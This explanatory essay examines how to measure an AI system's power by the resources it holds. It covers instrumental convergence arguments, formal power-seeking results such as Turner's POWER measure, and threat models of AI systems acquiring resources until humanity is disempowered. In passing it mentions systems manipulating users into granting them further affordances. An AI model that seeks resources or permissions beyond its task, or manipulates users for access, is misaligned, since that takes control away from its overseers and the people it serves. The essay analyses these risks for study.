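# Measuring AI Systems' Power by Their Resources

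## What it means to measure an AI system's power by its resources

A resource measure scores an AI system's power by counting what the system holds or can acquire, such as compute (processing hardware and the time to run it), money, energy, and influence over people. Resource measures are practical because chips and dollars come in units, and an analyst can count them without knowing what the system is trying to achieve. They also rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means are useful for a very wide range of ends. If the thesis is right, a system with more compute should be better able to achieve its goals, whatever they are.

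The political philosopher John Rawls compared citizens by their shares of primary goods, which he presumed people need whatever their plan of life. Critics doubted that his list treats all plans alike. Similarly, 100 units of compute may not give the same power to AI systems with very different goals. To tell whether they do, we first need to clarify what "power" means, because people use the word in at least four ways.

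### Holding, acquiring, being able and doing

If an AI system has $1 million of cloud credit, that credit is what it holds. It might use the credit to run a business, win customers and borrow, so what it could acquire may be worth many times more. The things it could bring about are outcomes rather than assets, such as a cured disease, a crashed market or a finished railway. What it does bring about is limited to the outcomes it has actually caused, which may be very little if it only sorts invoices.

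There is no sharp line between holding resources and being able to acquire them. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) define "resource control power" as the ability to allocate, withhold and generally control resources that matter to humanity, and they count potential control towards it. On their account, someone who could become king of the world but declines is powerful, though less so than the actual king, who can direct resources more easily because he doesn't first have to take the throne.

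From here on, "power" means the ability to bring about outcomes, unless the text says otherwise. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) says that an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Resources are a means of bringing about outcomes, and some theorists think it is a plain mistake to treat them as power itself. Peter Morriss named this mistake the vehicle fallacy. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replied that measuring resources relationally avoids the fallacy, since the power of money depends on how much of it other people have. On his view, we can tell little about the system's power from the $1 million until we know what its rivals can spend.

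What a system brings about is a poor guide to what it could bring about, because a powerful system may do little and luck may contribute to a dramatic result. Vetter points out in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that an agent that refrains from an action must have had the ability to perform it and chosen not to use it. People who test AI systems rely on a similar idea. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

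### Who holds what a system uses

Suppose an AI system runs on its developer's chips and spends its user's money. The developer can switch off the chips, and the user can cancel the card. If a system holds only the resources it owns, this one holds none and scores zero, no matter how much it does with the chips and money.

A useful measure of an AI system's power would count something close to what *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls affordances, the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to a system, such as internet access or permission to run code. Affordances are distinct from capabilities, but they partly determine how close a system comes to using its full capabilities in a given setting. Formal authority can be a misleading measure of power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that hiring software and risk-scoring models in effect make decisions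 even when humans formally retain final authority.

A resource measure should count what the system can direct. It should also record who can take each item back, because a budget that the user can cancel in a minute is worth less to the system than one nobody can cancel. The distinction between holding resources and acquiring them also shifts when a system can influence what users grant it. The *Playbook* warns that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them further affordances.

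Delegation also creates an accounting problem. If the same 100 graphics processors are listed among both the developer's assets and the system's affordances, an analyst who adds the two lists will count 200. In a comparison of humans with AI systems, assigning delegated hardware to its owner makes the AI share close to zero, while assigning it to the system that uses it makes the share large. This choice is an assumption, so the analyst has to state it.

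### Final goals and expected utility

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. Anything it wants only because it helps with something else is instrumental, and for most agents compute and money are instrumental. To reason about goals in general, theorists write a final goal as a utility function, a rule $u$ that assigns each possible outcome a number, here between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). Actions rarely guarantee an outcome, so the agent weighs each number by its probability. If a plan gives outcome $o$ the probability $p(o)$, the plan's expected utility is

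$$EU = \sum_o p(o)\,u(o).$$

Suppose an agent wants a bridge finished soon, and assigns utility 1 to a bridge this year, 0.6 to a bridge next year and 0 to no bridge. A risky plan has an even chance of finishing the bridge this year and otherwise produces no bridge, so its expected utility is 0.5. A safe plan that is certain to finish the bridge next year has expected utility 0.6, so the agent chooses the safe plan. Another agent, who assigns only 0.3 to a bridge next year, chooses the risky one. The two agents have the same options and beliefs, and choose differently only because their preferences differ.

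Tarsney concedes that it is a substantive assumption that agents maximise expected utility, but the assumption concerns how an agent chooses and leaves open what it wants. It is also weaker than it seems. Levinstein and Rushing note that almost any behaviour can be represented as maximising some utility function, so having one doesn't prove that an agent has a goal in the ordinary sense. Actual AI systems fit the assumption only loosely. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the context of deployment reshapes a language model's preferences. A single model may then be better described as several agents than as one agent with a fixed utility function $u$.

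With expected utility in hand it is possible to say exactly how much a resource must help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a limited result. Hold the environment and the goal fixed. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of policies (plans for acting) open to a system before it gains a resource, and $\Pi_2$ the set open to it afterwards. If every old option remains, with the same value and at no extra cost, then

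$$\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_2}V(\pi)\;\ge\;\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_1}V(\pi),$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the expected value of following policy $\pi$ and "sup" stands for the best value the system can reach or come arbitrarily close to. A free addition to the options can't lower the best attainable result. But the two sides may be equal, in which case the resource bought nothing, and the result doesn't establish that a trained system would use the new options well. Real resources also come with costs and constraints, and then even the inequality can fail.

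### Three uses for a power measure

One reason to measure an AI system's power is to predict its behaviour. An observer who doesn't know an agent's goals may still guess that it will pursue whatever helps with most goals. Some of these guesses are much safer than others. Levinstein and Rushing remark that the vast majority of people would take an easy $10 million, while many would actively avoid becoming President of the United States, although the presidency commands far more resources. An agent also may not pursue something just because it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

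Regulators and developers want a measure for a different purpose, setting limits. According to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose system poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). That figure counts the compute the developer used to make the system, not the compute the system holds. Other limits apply directly to what a system holds. *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark that casts a model as an autonomous system administrator, uses the minimum resources and permissions a task requires as its baseline and treats attempts to acquire more as power-seeking.

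The most demanding use is comparing the shares held by humans and by AI systems. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, and proposes that an AI system use metrics of this power to increase it and manage its distribution fairly. The paper lists growing inequality between individual humans and AI systems as one possible side effect.

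Describing power in shares suggests that there is a fixed total to divide. The total amount of compute is fixed at any given moment, but the total amount of ability may not be. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza at the same time, so dividing that power into percentages would not describe it correctly.

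### Three agents with 100 units each

Now take three agents that each control 100 units of compute, have the same skills and differ only in their final goals. One wants a single theorem proved, and the proof takes 10 units. One wants as many digits of pi as possible; suppose each unit buys a trillion. The last wants a village's free consent to a plan. Suppose the villagers would agree with probability 30%, that 5 units spent on translation and clear drafting raise this to 32%, and that further compute adds nothing. (The agent could use the rest to deceive the villagers or wear them down, but consent won that way wouldn't be free, and so wouldn't be what it wants.)

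| Compute held | Theorem | Digits of pi | Chance of free consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | not proved | 5 trillion | 32% |
| 50 units | proved | 50 trillion | 32% |
| 100 units | proved | 100 trillion | 32% |
| 200 units | proved | 200 trillion | 32% |

A measure that counts compute gives all three agents a score of 100, even though the theorem agent is certain to get everything it wants and the village agent will probably get nothing. Comparing those two agents' probabilities of success is reasonable because both goals are all-or-nothing. The pi agent is harder to compare with them because the example doesn't specify the maximum of its utility scale. It has reached a utility of 1 if the maximum is at 100 trillion digits, but only 0.1 if the maximum is at 1,000 trillion.

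The conversion rate, meaning how much progress towards a goal one more unit of a resource adds, does not depend on the scale. At 100 units the rate is zero for the theorem agent, because its goal is satiable (limited resources meet it in full), and for the village agent, because compute barely helps with its goal. Only the pi agent gains from the next unit. Tarsney lists money, energy and compute as candidates for all-purpose resources, which raise the chance of success at any goal, but he adds that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". The idealisation does not hold for the village agent.

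Even an agent that needs a great deal of compute may not need to hold it. Levinstein and Rushing discuss an AI that calculates pi and concludes that its most robust plan is to ensure that an economy can keep producing and improving computers, rather than to seize the chip factories. A count of this AI's holdings would be low, even though its long-run prospects might be excellent.

One can defend the equal scores on the grounds that the agents have the same skills and the same compute, so each could do anything the others could. The village agent could prove the theorem this afternoon if it wanted to. Tarsney notes that the ordinary concept of power is ambiguous on this point. It can mean the ability to bring about the outcomes one desires, or an ability whose extent doesn't depend on one's desires. The three agents are equal in the second sense, which may be the right one for setting limits,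 since a regulator who has misjudged an agent's goal still needs to know what the agent could do with 100 units. But it is the wrong sense for comparing how well placed humans and AI systems are to get what they want.

A resource measure is neutral in scoring if equal scores mean equal ability to achieve one's final goal, whatever that goal is. The measure in the example is not. Separately, a situation is neutral in competition if goals that start with equal resources can expect equal influence later. Suppose all three agents can rent out their compute and reinvest the proceeds at 5% a year. After ten years each can have about 163 units. The competition was neutral because no agent's goal held it back. The scoring is still as lopsided as before, because 163 units leave the village agent at 32%.

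The answers can differ in the other direction too. Suppose we replace the village agent with one that wants digits of the square root of two, again at a trillion per unit. With equal compute, this agent and the pi agent are equally able to get what they want. But if sponsors will pay for pi records and nobody will pay for the square root of two, the pi agent grows to 163 units while the other stays at 100, only because they want different things.

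People confuse the two questions. Paul Christiano's post *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) is about whether humans could match any strategy that an AI with other goals might use to gain flexible influence, meaning influence over the future that can later serve many different goals. In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether the assumption was only that humans could capture a similar amount of influence, or also that this influence would lead to an acceptable outcome. He complained that people, sometimes including himself, switched between the two meanings. The village agent illustrates why the distinction matters, since it can match its rivals unit for unit and still not get its consent.

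How much the questions differ depends on which kind of power the measure counts. If ability means what an agent's holdings can buy that day, counting present holdings correctly gives the pi agent and its rival the same score on the first day. Counting what each could acquire over ten years would put the pi agent ahead even on the first day, because the score would include the effect of the sponsors' taste.

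## The case that resources serve almost any goal

Resource measures rest on the claim that resources help with most goals. Compute does very little for the village agent, but one exception doesn't refute that claim. Writers on AI risk have defended it since at least 2008, first with examples and later with proofs. They mostly wanted to predict what advanced AI systems would do, but their case supports using resources to measure what such systems can do better than it supports those predictions.

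### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with very different goals will share certain "drives", such as improving themselves, protecting themselves and acquiring resources. His reasoning about self-improvement is typical. A system that picks whichever actions it expects to serve its goals has reason to improve its own software. The benefit can be very large because an improvement keeps helping for as long as the system runs, whether it plays chess or designs drugs.

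In a later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro argued that a chess robot will develop subgoals of getting more compute and money, because it needs compute to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. He added that systems will prefer to acquire resources early, because they can then use them for longer and stop others from getting them first.

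The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these drives into a general thesis in 2012. As Tarsney quotes him, a convergent instrumental goal is one whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" and would do so "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, lists the five he named: self-preservation, goal-preservation, cognitive enhancement, technological advancement and resource acquisition. An objection to one of these need not apply to the others. For instance, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which would not weaken the case for resource acquisition.

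Bostrom's wording fits all-or-nothing goals best. The theorem agent either gets its proof or doesn't, but the pi agent can always do a little better, so it is less clear what would "increase the chances" of its goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal, and questions whether existing accounts can support the alarming versions of the thesis. One workable account is that a resource promotes a goal if it raises the expected utility the agent can reach. This definition counts any increase, however small, but an analyst who wants to put numbers on power also needs to know how large the increase is.

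### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of Omohundro's argument. In the model, an agent acts in a universe of $n$ separate regions. At each step it divides its resources among the regions, or leaves some aside, and the actions it can take in a region depend on what it has allocated there. An action changes the state of its region and may use up or produce resources. The term "resources" is broad and includes technology, which the model treats as whatever lets the agent turn some resources into others.

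When the agent stops, it values the result by looking at the final state $s_i$ of each region and adding up:

$$U(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i(s_i).$$

The agent chooses the strategy that maximizes this total. If $U_i$ is the same whatever happens in a region, the agent is indifferent to that region, and anything it does there is purely instrumental. The paper's term for a profitable venture is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that may borrow some of the agent's resources but returns them along with something new.

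Suppose an agent wants to compute as many digits of pi as it can in a laboratory, and is indifferent to what happens in a nearby desert. It can compute 50 trillion digits with the laboratory's own energy. If some idle robots put up solar panels in the desert and come back, the extra energy would let it compute 60 trillion. By the paper's second theorem, every optimal strategy then draws resources from the desert. Leaving the desert alone yields at most 50 trillion digits, and since the agent values the desert the same either way, the strategy that yields 60 trillion is better.

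The third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the desert. If the difference between the best and worst possible desert is worth 8 trillion digits to the agent, it still puts up the panels, since 60 is more than 50 + 8. If the difference is worth 12 trillion, the theorem no longer guarantees this, and the agent's choice depends on how much damage the panels do.

Neither theorem covers the theorem agent once it has enough compute, because both require that new resources make a better outcome possible, and no further resource could improve its result. Only the paper's first theorem still applies. It says that if a cheap lunch fits alongside an optimal strategy, then *some* optimal strategy takes it. But leaving the desert alone is also optimal, so the theorem gives no reason to expect panels there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares read the result as showing how hard it is to rule out that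 an agent will exploit a region it doesn't care about. That seems right, but it is a much weaker conclusion than the one about the pi agent.

They illustrate the model with a toy world, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of $m$ cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it may give some regions more weight than others. If it gives a region no weight, and at least $m$ zeros remain to be flipped elsewhere, then every optimal strategy burns all the cells in that region or all but one.

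The Bit Universe result covers only goals for which each additional 1 in a region counts as much as the last. An agent that wanted just one particular cell set to 1 would have to burn at most one other cell, however large the universe. So the example shows that resources matter to agents that want a lot, but it doesn't show how many goals are like that.

The model also represents compute awkwardly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat the agent as separate from its environment, and they can account for computational resources only through devices they call ad hoc, such as an agent that normally acts once every hundred turns but acts more often when it acquires the right items. They also concede that real systems can't literally maximise expected utility and will have to rely on approximations, so the model is a poor guide to when a limited system would start acquiring resources.

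### Choosing from a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney objects that proofs of this kind depend on substantial assumptions about the environment, such as its division into regions. His framework requires only a decision tree, a branching diagram in which some forks are the agent's choices, others are chance events with known probabilities, and every path ends in an outcome. Once the agent chooses a strategy for the whole tree, each outcome has a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. Different strategies yield different lotteries, so at any point in the tree the agent has a set of lotteries to choose from.

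An observer who doesn't know an agent's final goal can treat its utility function as drawn at random from a probability distribution. Tarsney places three conditions on this distribution. It must be symmetric, so that swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a function more or less likely. It must be regular, so that it doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions. And it must give probability zero to functions that value every outcome equally, since an agent with no preferences among outcomes hardly has a goal. He assumes nothing else about the distribution, because further assumptions would amount to knowing something about the agent.

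Under his simplest definition, power as inclusion, an agent has more power in position A than in position B if A offers every lottery that B does and at least one more. According to his Proposition 1, an agent with a randomly generated utility function who chooses between the two positions, breaking ties at random, is more likely to choose A than B.

For example, take three possible outcomes, $a$, $b$ and $c$. At B the agent's only lottery gives each a probability of 1/3. At A it can have that lottery or another one, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Moving from the old lottery to the new one changes its expected utility by

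$$\tfrac16\left(u(a)-\frac{u(b)+u(c)}{2}\right).$$

An agent gains from the move if it values $a$ above the average of $b$ and $c$, and otherwise it can keep the old lottery and lose nothing. If the three utilities are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, half of all agents strictly prefer A. The other half are indifferent and toss a coin, so 75% of agents choose A.

The general proof works the same way. Because the agent can randomise between strategies, B's set of lotteries has no dents or gaps. If A offers a lottery that B doesn't, a standard result in geometry guarantees that some utility function ranks that lottery above everything in B's set. Utility functions close to that one give the same ranking. By regularity, the set of these functions has positive probability, so some agents strictly prefer A, while none strictly prefer B.

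Tarsney's second, more demanding definition requires the whole of B's set to lie in the interior of A's, so that at A the agent could adjust any lottery available at B at least slightly in every direction. An agent with a randomly generated utility function will then choose A with probability 1 (Proposition 2). The agent values some outcomes more than others, so at A it can improve on the best lottery at B by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It will even accept a risk of something bad to get to A, if the risk is small enough.

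Interiority guarantees a gain for practically every goal, but the gains can differ in size. In the earlier lottery, where each outcome has a probability of 1/3, a new resource might let the agent add either up to 5 percentage points to the probability of $a$ or up to 1 point to that of $b$ or $c$, taking the points from any other outcome. If $u(c)$ lies between 0 and 1, an agent with $u(a)=1$ and $u(b)=0$ gains 0.05, while an agent with those two values reversed gains 0.01. Both agents are certain to want the resource, but the first gains five times as much from it. So even when a resource satisfies the strongest kind of instrumental convergence, a measure that counts it may not be neutral in scoring.

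Tarsney also considers how well real resources fit the two definitions. He thinks survival and information fit fairly well. A dead agent has only the lottery that results from doing nothing, and a living agent can usually get that lottery by doing nothing. An agent that receives free information can ignore it and act as it would have acted anyway. He regards the connection to money, energy and compute as more tenuous, and admits that it is idealised. The propositions are about sets of lotteries, and no theorem establishes the separate empirical claim that another 100 units of compute expand an agent's set in every direction.

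The three agents from the earlier example all choose from the same set of lotteries. Doubling their compute doesn't change the certainty of a proof or the 32% ceiling on the villagers' free consent. The old set already reaches those limits, so it can't lie in the interior of the new one, and Proposition 2 doesn't apply. At best, the extra compute gives more power by inclusion, in which case the pi agent gains and the other two are indifferent.

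Even inclusion may be too strict a requirement. Tarsney admits that real agents will rarely if ever face options that either definition ranks, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. He defends the results as useful idealisations, like theorems about infinitely repeated games, and also tries looser definitions that rank more pairs of positions but offer weaker guarantees.

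### When more resources leave an agent worse off

Proposition 1 relies on the fact that adding lotteries to a set can't lower the best expected utility in it. Like the inequality from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, this limited result depends on the premise that the old options remain, unchanged in value and in what they require. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that resources are "never detrimental", which is true by construction in their model because whatever the agent doesn't allocate carries over in full to the next step. Outside the model, the premise can fail in at least three ways.

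The most obvious way a resource can set an agent back is through its upkeep. Suppose an agent has $100, and each dollar it spends on its goal adds half a percentage point to its chance of success, for a maximum of 50%. It then acquires a server that costs $20 to run and that it can neither sell nor switch off. The remaining $80 gives it a 40% chance, and if the server's work adds 5 points, its total is 45%, which is lower than before. For an agent with the same budget but a different goal, the server's work might add 30 points, raising its chance from 50% to 70%. A measure of power that counts hardware would rise by the same amount for both agents.

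Rivals can do similar damage without removing any of the agent's options. Suppose a small, unnoticed agent has a plan with a 60% chance of working. If it doubles its holdings, a competitor notices and blocks the plan a quarter of the time. The plan's chance of working then falls to 45% unless the new resources improve it. To restore the original 60%, they would have to make the plan 80% likely to work when nobody blocks it. Gallow makes the related point that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model largely excludes such reactions. What happens in a region depends only on its current state and on what the agent does there, so nobody in the region can react to a stockpile the agent has built up elsewhere.

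Resources can also come with conditions that leave an agent less able to achieve its goal. A sponsor might give the pi agent 50 extra units of compute provided that it devotes half of all its compute to weather forecasts. The agent would then hold 150 units instead of 100 but could use only 75 for its goal. Its score on a resource measure would rise by half, even though it would compute a quarter fewer digits, 75 trillion instead of 100 trillion.

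The pi agent could have turned the sponsor down. An *offer* of resources can't hurt an agent that is free to refuse it, apart from the effort of thinking it over. Gallow points out that longer menus take more deliberation, and that wanting a curated list isn't irrational. So the limited result is fairly safe for offers. But resource measures count what an agent holds, which can include things it accepted by mistake, inherited, or acquired before its circumstances changed. An analyst can correct for some of this by subtracting upkeep and leaving out whatever the agent has to spend on someone else's purposes. Hostile attention is harder to subtract because it depends on what other people know and want.

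Information can also leave an agent worse off, at least when others can predict what it will do. Gallow describes an agent that wants only paperclips and will soon have the chance to hand one over. A predictor who is never wrong has already given it 100 paperclips if, and only if, it is going to hand one over. The agent decides by asking which choice it would be most glad to learn it had made. If it knows the prediction, it will see no point in handing one over, so the predictor will have given it nothing. If it doesn't know, it will hand one over, because doing so is evidence that it has been given the 100. The agent can foresee this, so unless it can bind itself to a plan, it will give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction and finish with 9 instead of 0. The case is far-fetched, but it shows that "you can always ignore free information" assumes that the agent's later self will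 go along with ignoring it.

### From useful to pursued

Whether an agent will pursue resources is a separate question from whether they would help it. Bostrom's definition combines two claims that Thorstad separates. *Goal Realization* is the claim that several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad adds a third claim, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, that agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

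Gallow draws the line between the first two claims in nearly the same place, and gives a homely reason for it. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow achieve many ends, but trying to become one would take more time than the money is worth, and would probably fail. Some numbers make the gap clearer. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of achieving its goal, and a certain resource would raise this to 60%. An attempt to get the resource succeeds one time in five, and a failed attempt leaves the agent at 45%. Trying gives it an overall chance of

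$$0.2\times 60\%+0.8\times 45\%=48\%,$$

so it does better not to try, even though the resource would certainly be useful. Sometimes the delay alone is enough. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would just keep you waiting if it stopped to hoard resources first.

One might reply that acquiring resources would have such small drawbacks for a superintelligent agent that the two claims amount to the same thing. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming that the drawbacks are small means assuming something about its desires. This answer seems only partly right. How much an agent minds a delay depends on what it wants, but its chance of failing depends largely on its skill, and a more capable agent should fail less often. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a version of the first reply using physical quantities. They estimate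 that a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds around 100 million more as chemical energy in living matter, and they find it implausible that a powerful agent would judge this energy not worth the trouble of collecting.

Gallow also tests the second claim directly, with a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, however many resources each brings. In a series of choices, the agent is biased towards acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose it sees five prizes, one per day, and may take only one. If it is equally likely to want any of them most, it will take the first prize 20% of the time and wait 80%. This bias gives some support to the idea that agents will keep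 their options open, but it can also lead an agent to play Russian roulette, if survivors get to choose again and anyone who declines to play has no more choices to make.

Gallow and Tarsney appear to contradict each other mainly because they count different things as an outcome. In Tarsney's examples, an agent can reach the same outcome from a more or less powerful position, which allows one set of lotteries to include another. Gallow argues that real agents may also care how they reached an outcome, in which case a full description of the outcome includes the choices they made. No two options then lead to the same outcome, so neither set includes the other. The village agent, for example, distinguishes free consent from consent it got by wearing people down. Tarsney accepts that no goal is certain to attract every agent, because an agent could have a strong enough aversion to seeking power.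 He adds that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even harder to establish. Thorstad gives the example of money, which most people pursue to some degree, though few rob banks and hardly any seek control over all of humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about nation-states, which seek power without necessarily destroying all their competitors, because they may also value people elsewhere to some degree. The best argument for the stronger claim concerns agents with a real prospect of near-total control. Tarsney notes that for every agent that maximises expected utility, being able to bring about any outcome with certainty is at least as good as any other position, and coming close to it is nearly as good. In a world of many competing powers, where nobody can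 hope for that much control, he thinks convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what agents will do. Alexander Turner and colleagues, among others, have tried to prove more general power-seeking results by averaging over many goals, but Thorstad disputes that their theorems support the catastrophic claim.

### Which claim a measure needs

Measuring ability by resources requires only Goal Realization. If 100 units of compute would help a system achieve its goal, they add to its power whether or not it would have sought them, just as an heir can be rich without having tried to be. The bank-robbery and billionaire examples are therefore no objection to counting resources as a sign of ability, and neither is the unlikelihood of a catastrophe. A regulator who caps a system's compute also relies on compute being useful for the things the system might do. How strongly the system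 seeks more compute affects only how often the cap will matter.

But Goal Realization is only a claim about the direction in which resources change an agent's ability to achieve its goal. For one agent with a fixed goal, more resources never reduce that ability, provided that the analyst has subtracted upkeep and allowed for any conditions attached to the resources, and that nobody reacts badly to the larger holding. This justifies saying that a system with 200 units is at least as well placed as the same system was with 100. To compare two systems with different goals at 100 units each, we would also need to know their conversion rates, and nothing in the case from Omohundro to Tarsney implies that these are equal.

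Forecasting an agent's behaviour requires Goal Pursuit, and therefore facts that a resource score leaves out: what the agent would have to give up to acquire more, how likely the attempt is to succeed, what else it could do with its time, whether it objects to the means, and how much more it still needs. Suppose the theorem agent and the pi agent each hold 100 units, and another 100 come up for auction. They have the same score, but the theorem agent has no reason to bid, while the pi agent would give up almost anything it can't use to compute digits.

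## Measures that average an agent's ability over many goals

A count of compute can't show how much an agent gains when its compute grows from 100 units to 200, because it leaves out the rate at which compute converts into ability. An analyst can instead measure ability directly by listing many goals the agent might have, working out how well it could do at each one from its current situation, and combining the results into a single number. Compute and money then affect the measure only as far as they improve those results.

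Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proposed the best-known measure of this kind, POWER, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Like Tarsney, they treat the agent's goal as a random draw. But they use POWER to score a single position by how well an agent could do from there, while Tarsney asks which of two positions an agent would choose.

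### States, actions and rewards

The definition of POWER uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The model has finite sets of states and actions. In state $s$ the agent picks an action $a$, and the world moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function $R$ assigns each state a number, and the agent collects $R(s)$ at each step it spends in $s$. The reward function represents the agent's final goal.

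A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, since the agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The optimal value of a state is the most discounted reward that any policy can be expected to collect from it:

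$$V^*_R(s,\gamma)=\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\right].$$

These goals are narrower than utility functions over outcomes. The model assigns rewards to states, so it can represent an agent that cares how it reached a state only if the states record enough history. For the village agent, the states would have to record how the villagers came to agree. The model also treats all other agents as part of the environment, so it must be extended to measure the POWER of several agents at once.

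### The definition of POWER

For a goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions, Turner and colleagues define

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the most discounted reward the agent could expect under reward function $R$, minus the reward for the starting state $s$, which the agent can't control. The expectation averages this difference over the goals in $\mathcal{D}$. The remaining rewards have weights $\gamma,\gamma^2,\gamma^3$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and the fraction in front rescales them to add up to 1. So POWER is a weighted average of reward per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too. Without the rescaling, the total would usually grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

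The formula for POWER doesn't include the agent's actual goal. The theorem agent, the pi agent and the village agent have the same skills and compute, so they have the same POWER, just as they have the same compute count. But the theorem agent is certain to achieve its goal and the village agent probably isn't, so agents with equal POWER can differ in their ability to achieve their own final goals. By this test, neither POWER nor the compute count is neutral in scoring.

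POWER also estimates how much a resource helps. Suppose $\mathcal{D}$ gives the three agents' goals equal weight, and the pi agent's scale has a maximum of 1,000 trillion digits. Ignoring discounting, average success is $(1+0.1+0.32)/3\approx0.47$ with 100 units of compute and $(1+0.2+0.32)/3\approx0.51$ with 200 units, so doubling the compute raises the average by only 7%. If $\mathcal{D}$ instead gives 90% of the weight to the pi goal and 5% to each of the others, the average rises from 0.156 to 0.246, or by 58%. The difference between 7% and 58% comes entirely from the analyst's choice of weights. Lowering the maximum of the pi agent's scale to 200 trillion digits would make both percentages larger.

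### What another option is worth

The effect of the goal distribution is easiest to see when an agent makes a single choice. Suppose the agent can move from state $s$ to any of $k$ end states, and then stays there. If it picks an end state with reward $r$, it receives $r$ at every later step, so the weighted average is $r$ whatever the discount rate. A good agent picks the end state with the highest reward, so POWER is the expected value of the highest of $k$ rewards.

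If the rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the highest is below $x$ only when all $k$ of them are, which has probability $x^k$. This gives

$$\text{POWER}=\int_0^1(1-x^k)\,dx=\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

One option gives 0.5, two give about 0.67 and three give 0.75. Returns diminish quickly, and the tenth option adds less than 0.01.

Suppose instead that each end state either satisfies the agent completely, with probability $p$, or is worth nothing to it. The agent succeeds if at least one of the $k$ end states satisfies it, so POWER is $1-(1-p)^k$. The pickier the agent's goals are, the smaller $p$ is.

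| Options | Uniform rewards | Picky goals ($p=0.01$) | Easy goals ($p=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.030 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.096 | almost 1 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.634 | almost 1 |

A second option adds 0.09 to POWER if goals are easy, but only about 0.01 if they are picky. The tenth option still adds about 0.009 for picky goals, but less than a billionth for easy ones. Analysts who agree on every fact about the environment can therefore disagree about how much additional options matter. Those who assume picky goals will conclude that power grows almost in proportion to the number of options, at least up to a few dozen, while those who assume easy goals will conclude that options after the third don't matter. In extreme cases, even the ranking of two states depends on the goal distribution.

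Both formulas assume that the rewards are independent. If three end states are identical hotel rooms, an agent that likes one will like them all, and its POWER with uniform rewards falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

Discounting matters when the options are some distance away. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor for ten steps before it can choose among three end states, and that it collects an average reward of 0.5 per step on the way. With uniform rewards and a discount rate of $\gamma$, its POWER is $0.5+0.25\gamma^{10}$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this is about 0.73, which is more than the 0.67 from an immediate choice between two end states. At $\gamma=0.5$ it is barely above 0.5. The two positions have equal POWER when $\gamma$ is about 0.96, so a measure of power also has to specify the agent's discount rate.

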